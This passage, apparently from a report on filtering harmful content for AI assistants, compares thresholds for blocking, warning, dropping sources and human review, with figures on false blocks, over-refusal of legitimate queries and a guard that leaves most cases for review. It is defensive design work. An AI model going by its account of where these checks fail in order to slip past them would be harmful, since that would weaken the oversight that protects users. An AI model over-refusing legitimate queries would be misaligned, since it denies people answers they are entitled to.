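The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged query. Suppose that failing to stop a harmful case costs 50 units and wrongly blocking a harmless query costs 1. Suppose also that a warning prevents half of the harm and costs a harmless user 0.1. If *p* is the probability that a case is harmful, the expected benefits are

- blocking: 50*p* - (1 - *p*)
- warning: 25*p* - 0.1 × (1 - *p*)

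With these invented values, the operator should do nothing if *p* is below about 0.4%, show a warning between 0.4% and 3.5%, and block above that. A warning requires less evidence than a block because a mistaken warning does less harm. The calculation requires scores that can be read as probabilities in the operator's own traffic, and few filters provide them without adjustment.

For a search assistant, dropping a citation is often the best response to a suspicious page. In the example with two checks, the page check wrongly blocked about 4,945 harmless queries. If it instead removed the flagged page before the model read it and let the assistant answer from the other pages, most of those users would still get an answer. But a check that wrongly flagged 34.42% of harmless addresses, as the address classifier did, would remove about a third of the good sources.

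A warning keeps the source available, which suits pages that may be unreliable but have some value, such as a forum discussion of a medicine's side effects. It is a poor response to malware, because one click can be enough to cause harm. Restricting the search to approved sources works better for sensitive subjects with well-known authorities. The assistant could answer a flagged medical question using only health services' pages, so a user whose question was flagged by mistake would still get an answer, though from a narrower range of sources.

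A flag can also add to a running risk score without triggering any response by itself. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, uses this approach for three of its seven layers. It estimates that the system would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries if every layer could block independently, but less than 3% if some layers could only raise the score. Both figures are based on assumed error rates, not measurements on real users.

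Human review is the most careful response but also the slowest. The query filter in the example flags 10,390 queries, which one person would need about 87 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Few users would wait for a review, so it is more practical for samples, appeals and decisions about whether to block a whole site.

The amount of review can also grow unexpectedly. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set its confidence threshold so that it would decide at least 80% of cases, leaving at most 20% for review. Without special training to make its confidence more reliable, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three unfamiliar test sets, leaving around 60% for review. An operator who plans to rely on reviewers should measure this share again whenever the guard or the traffic changes.
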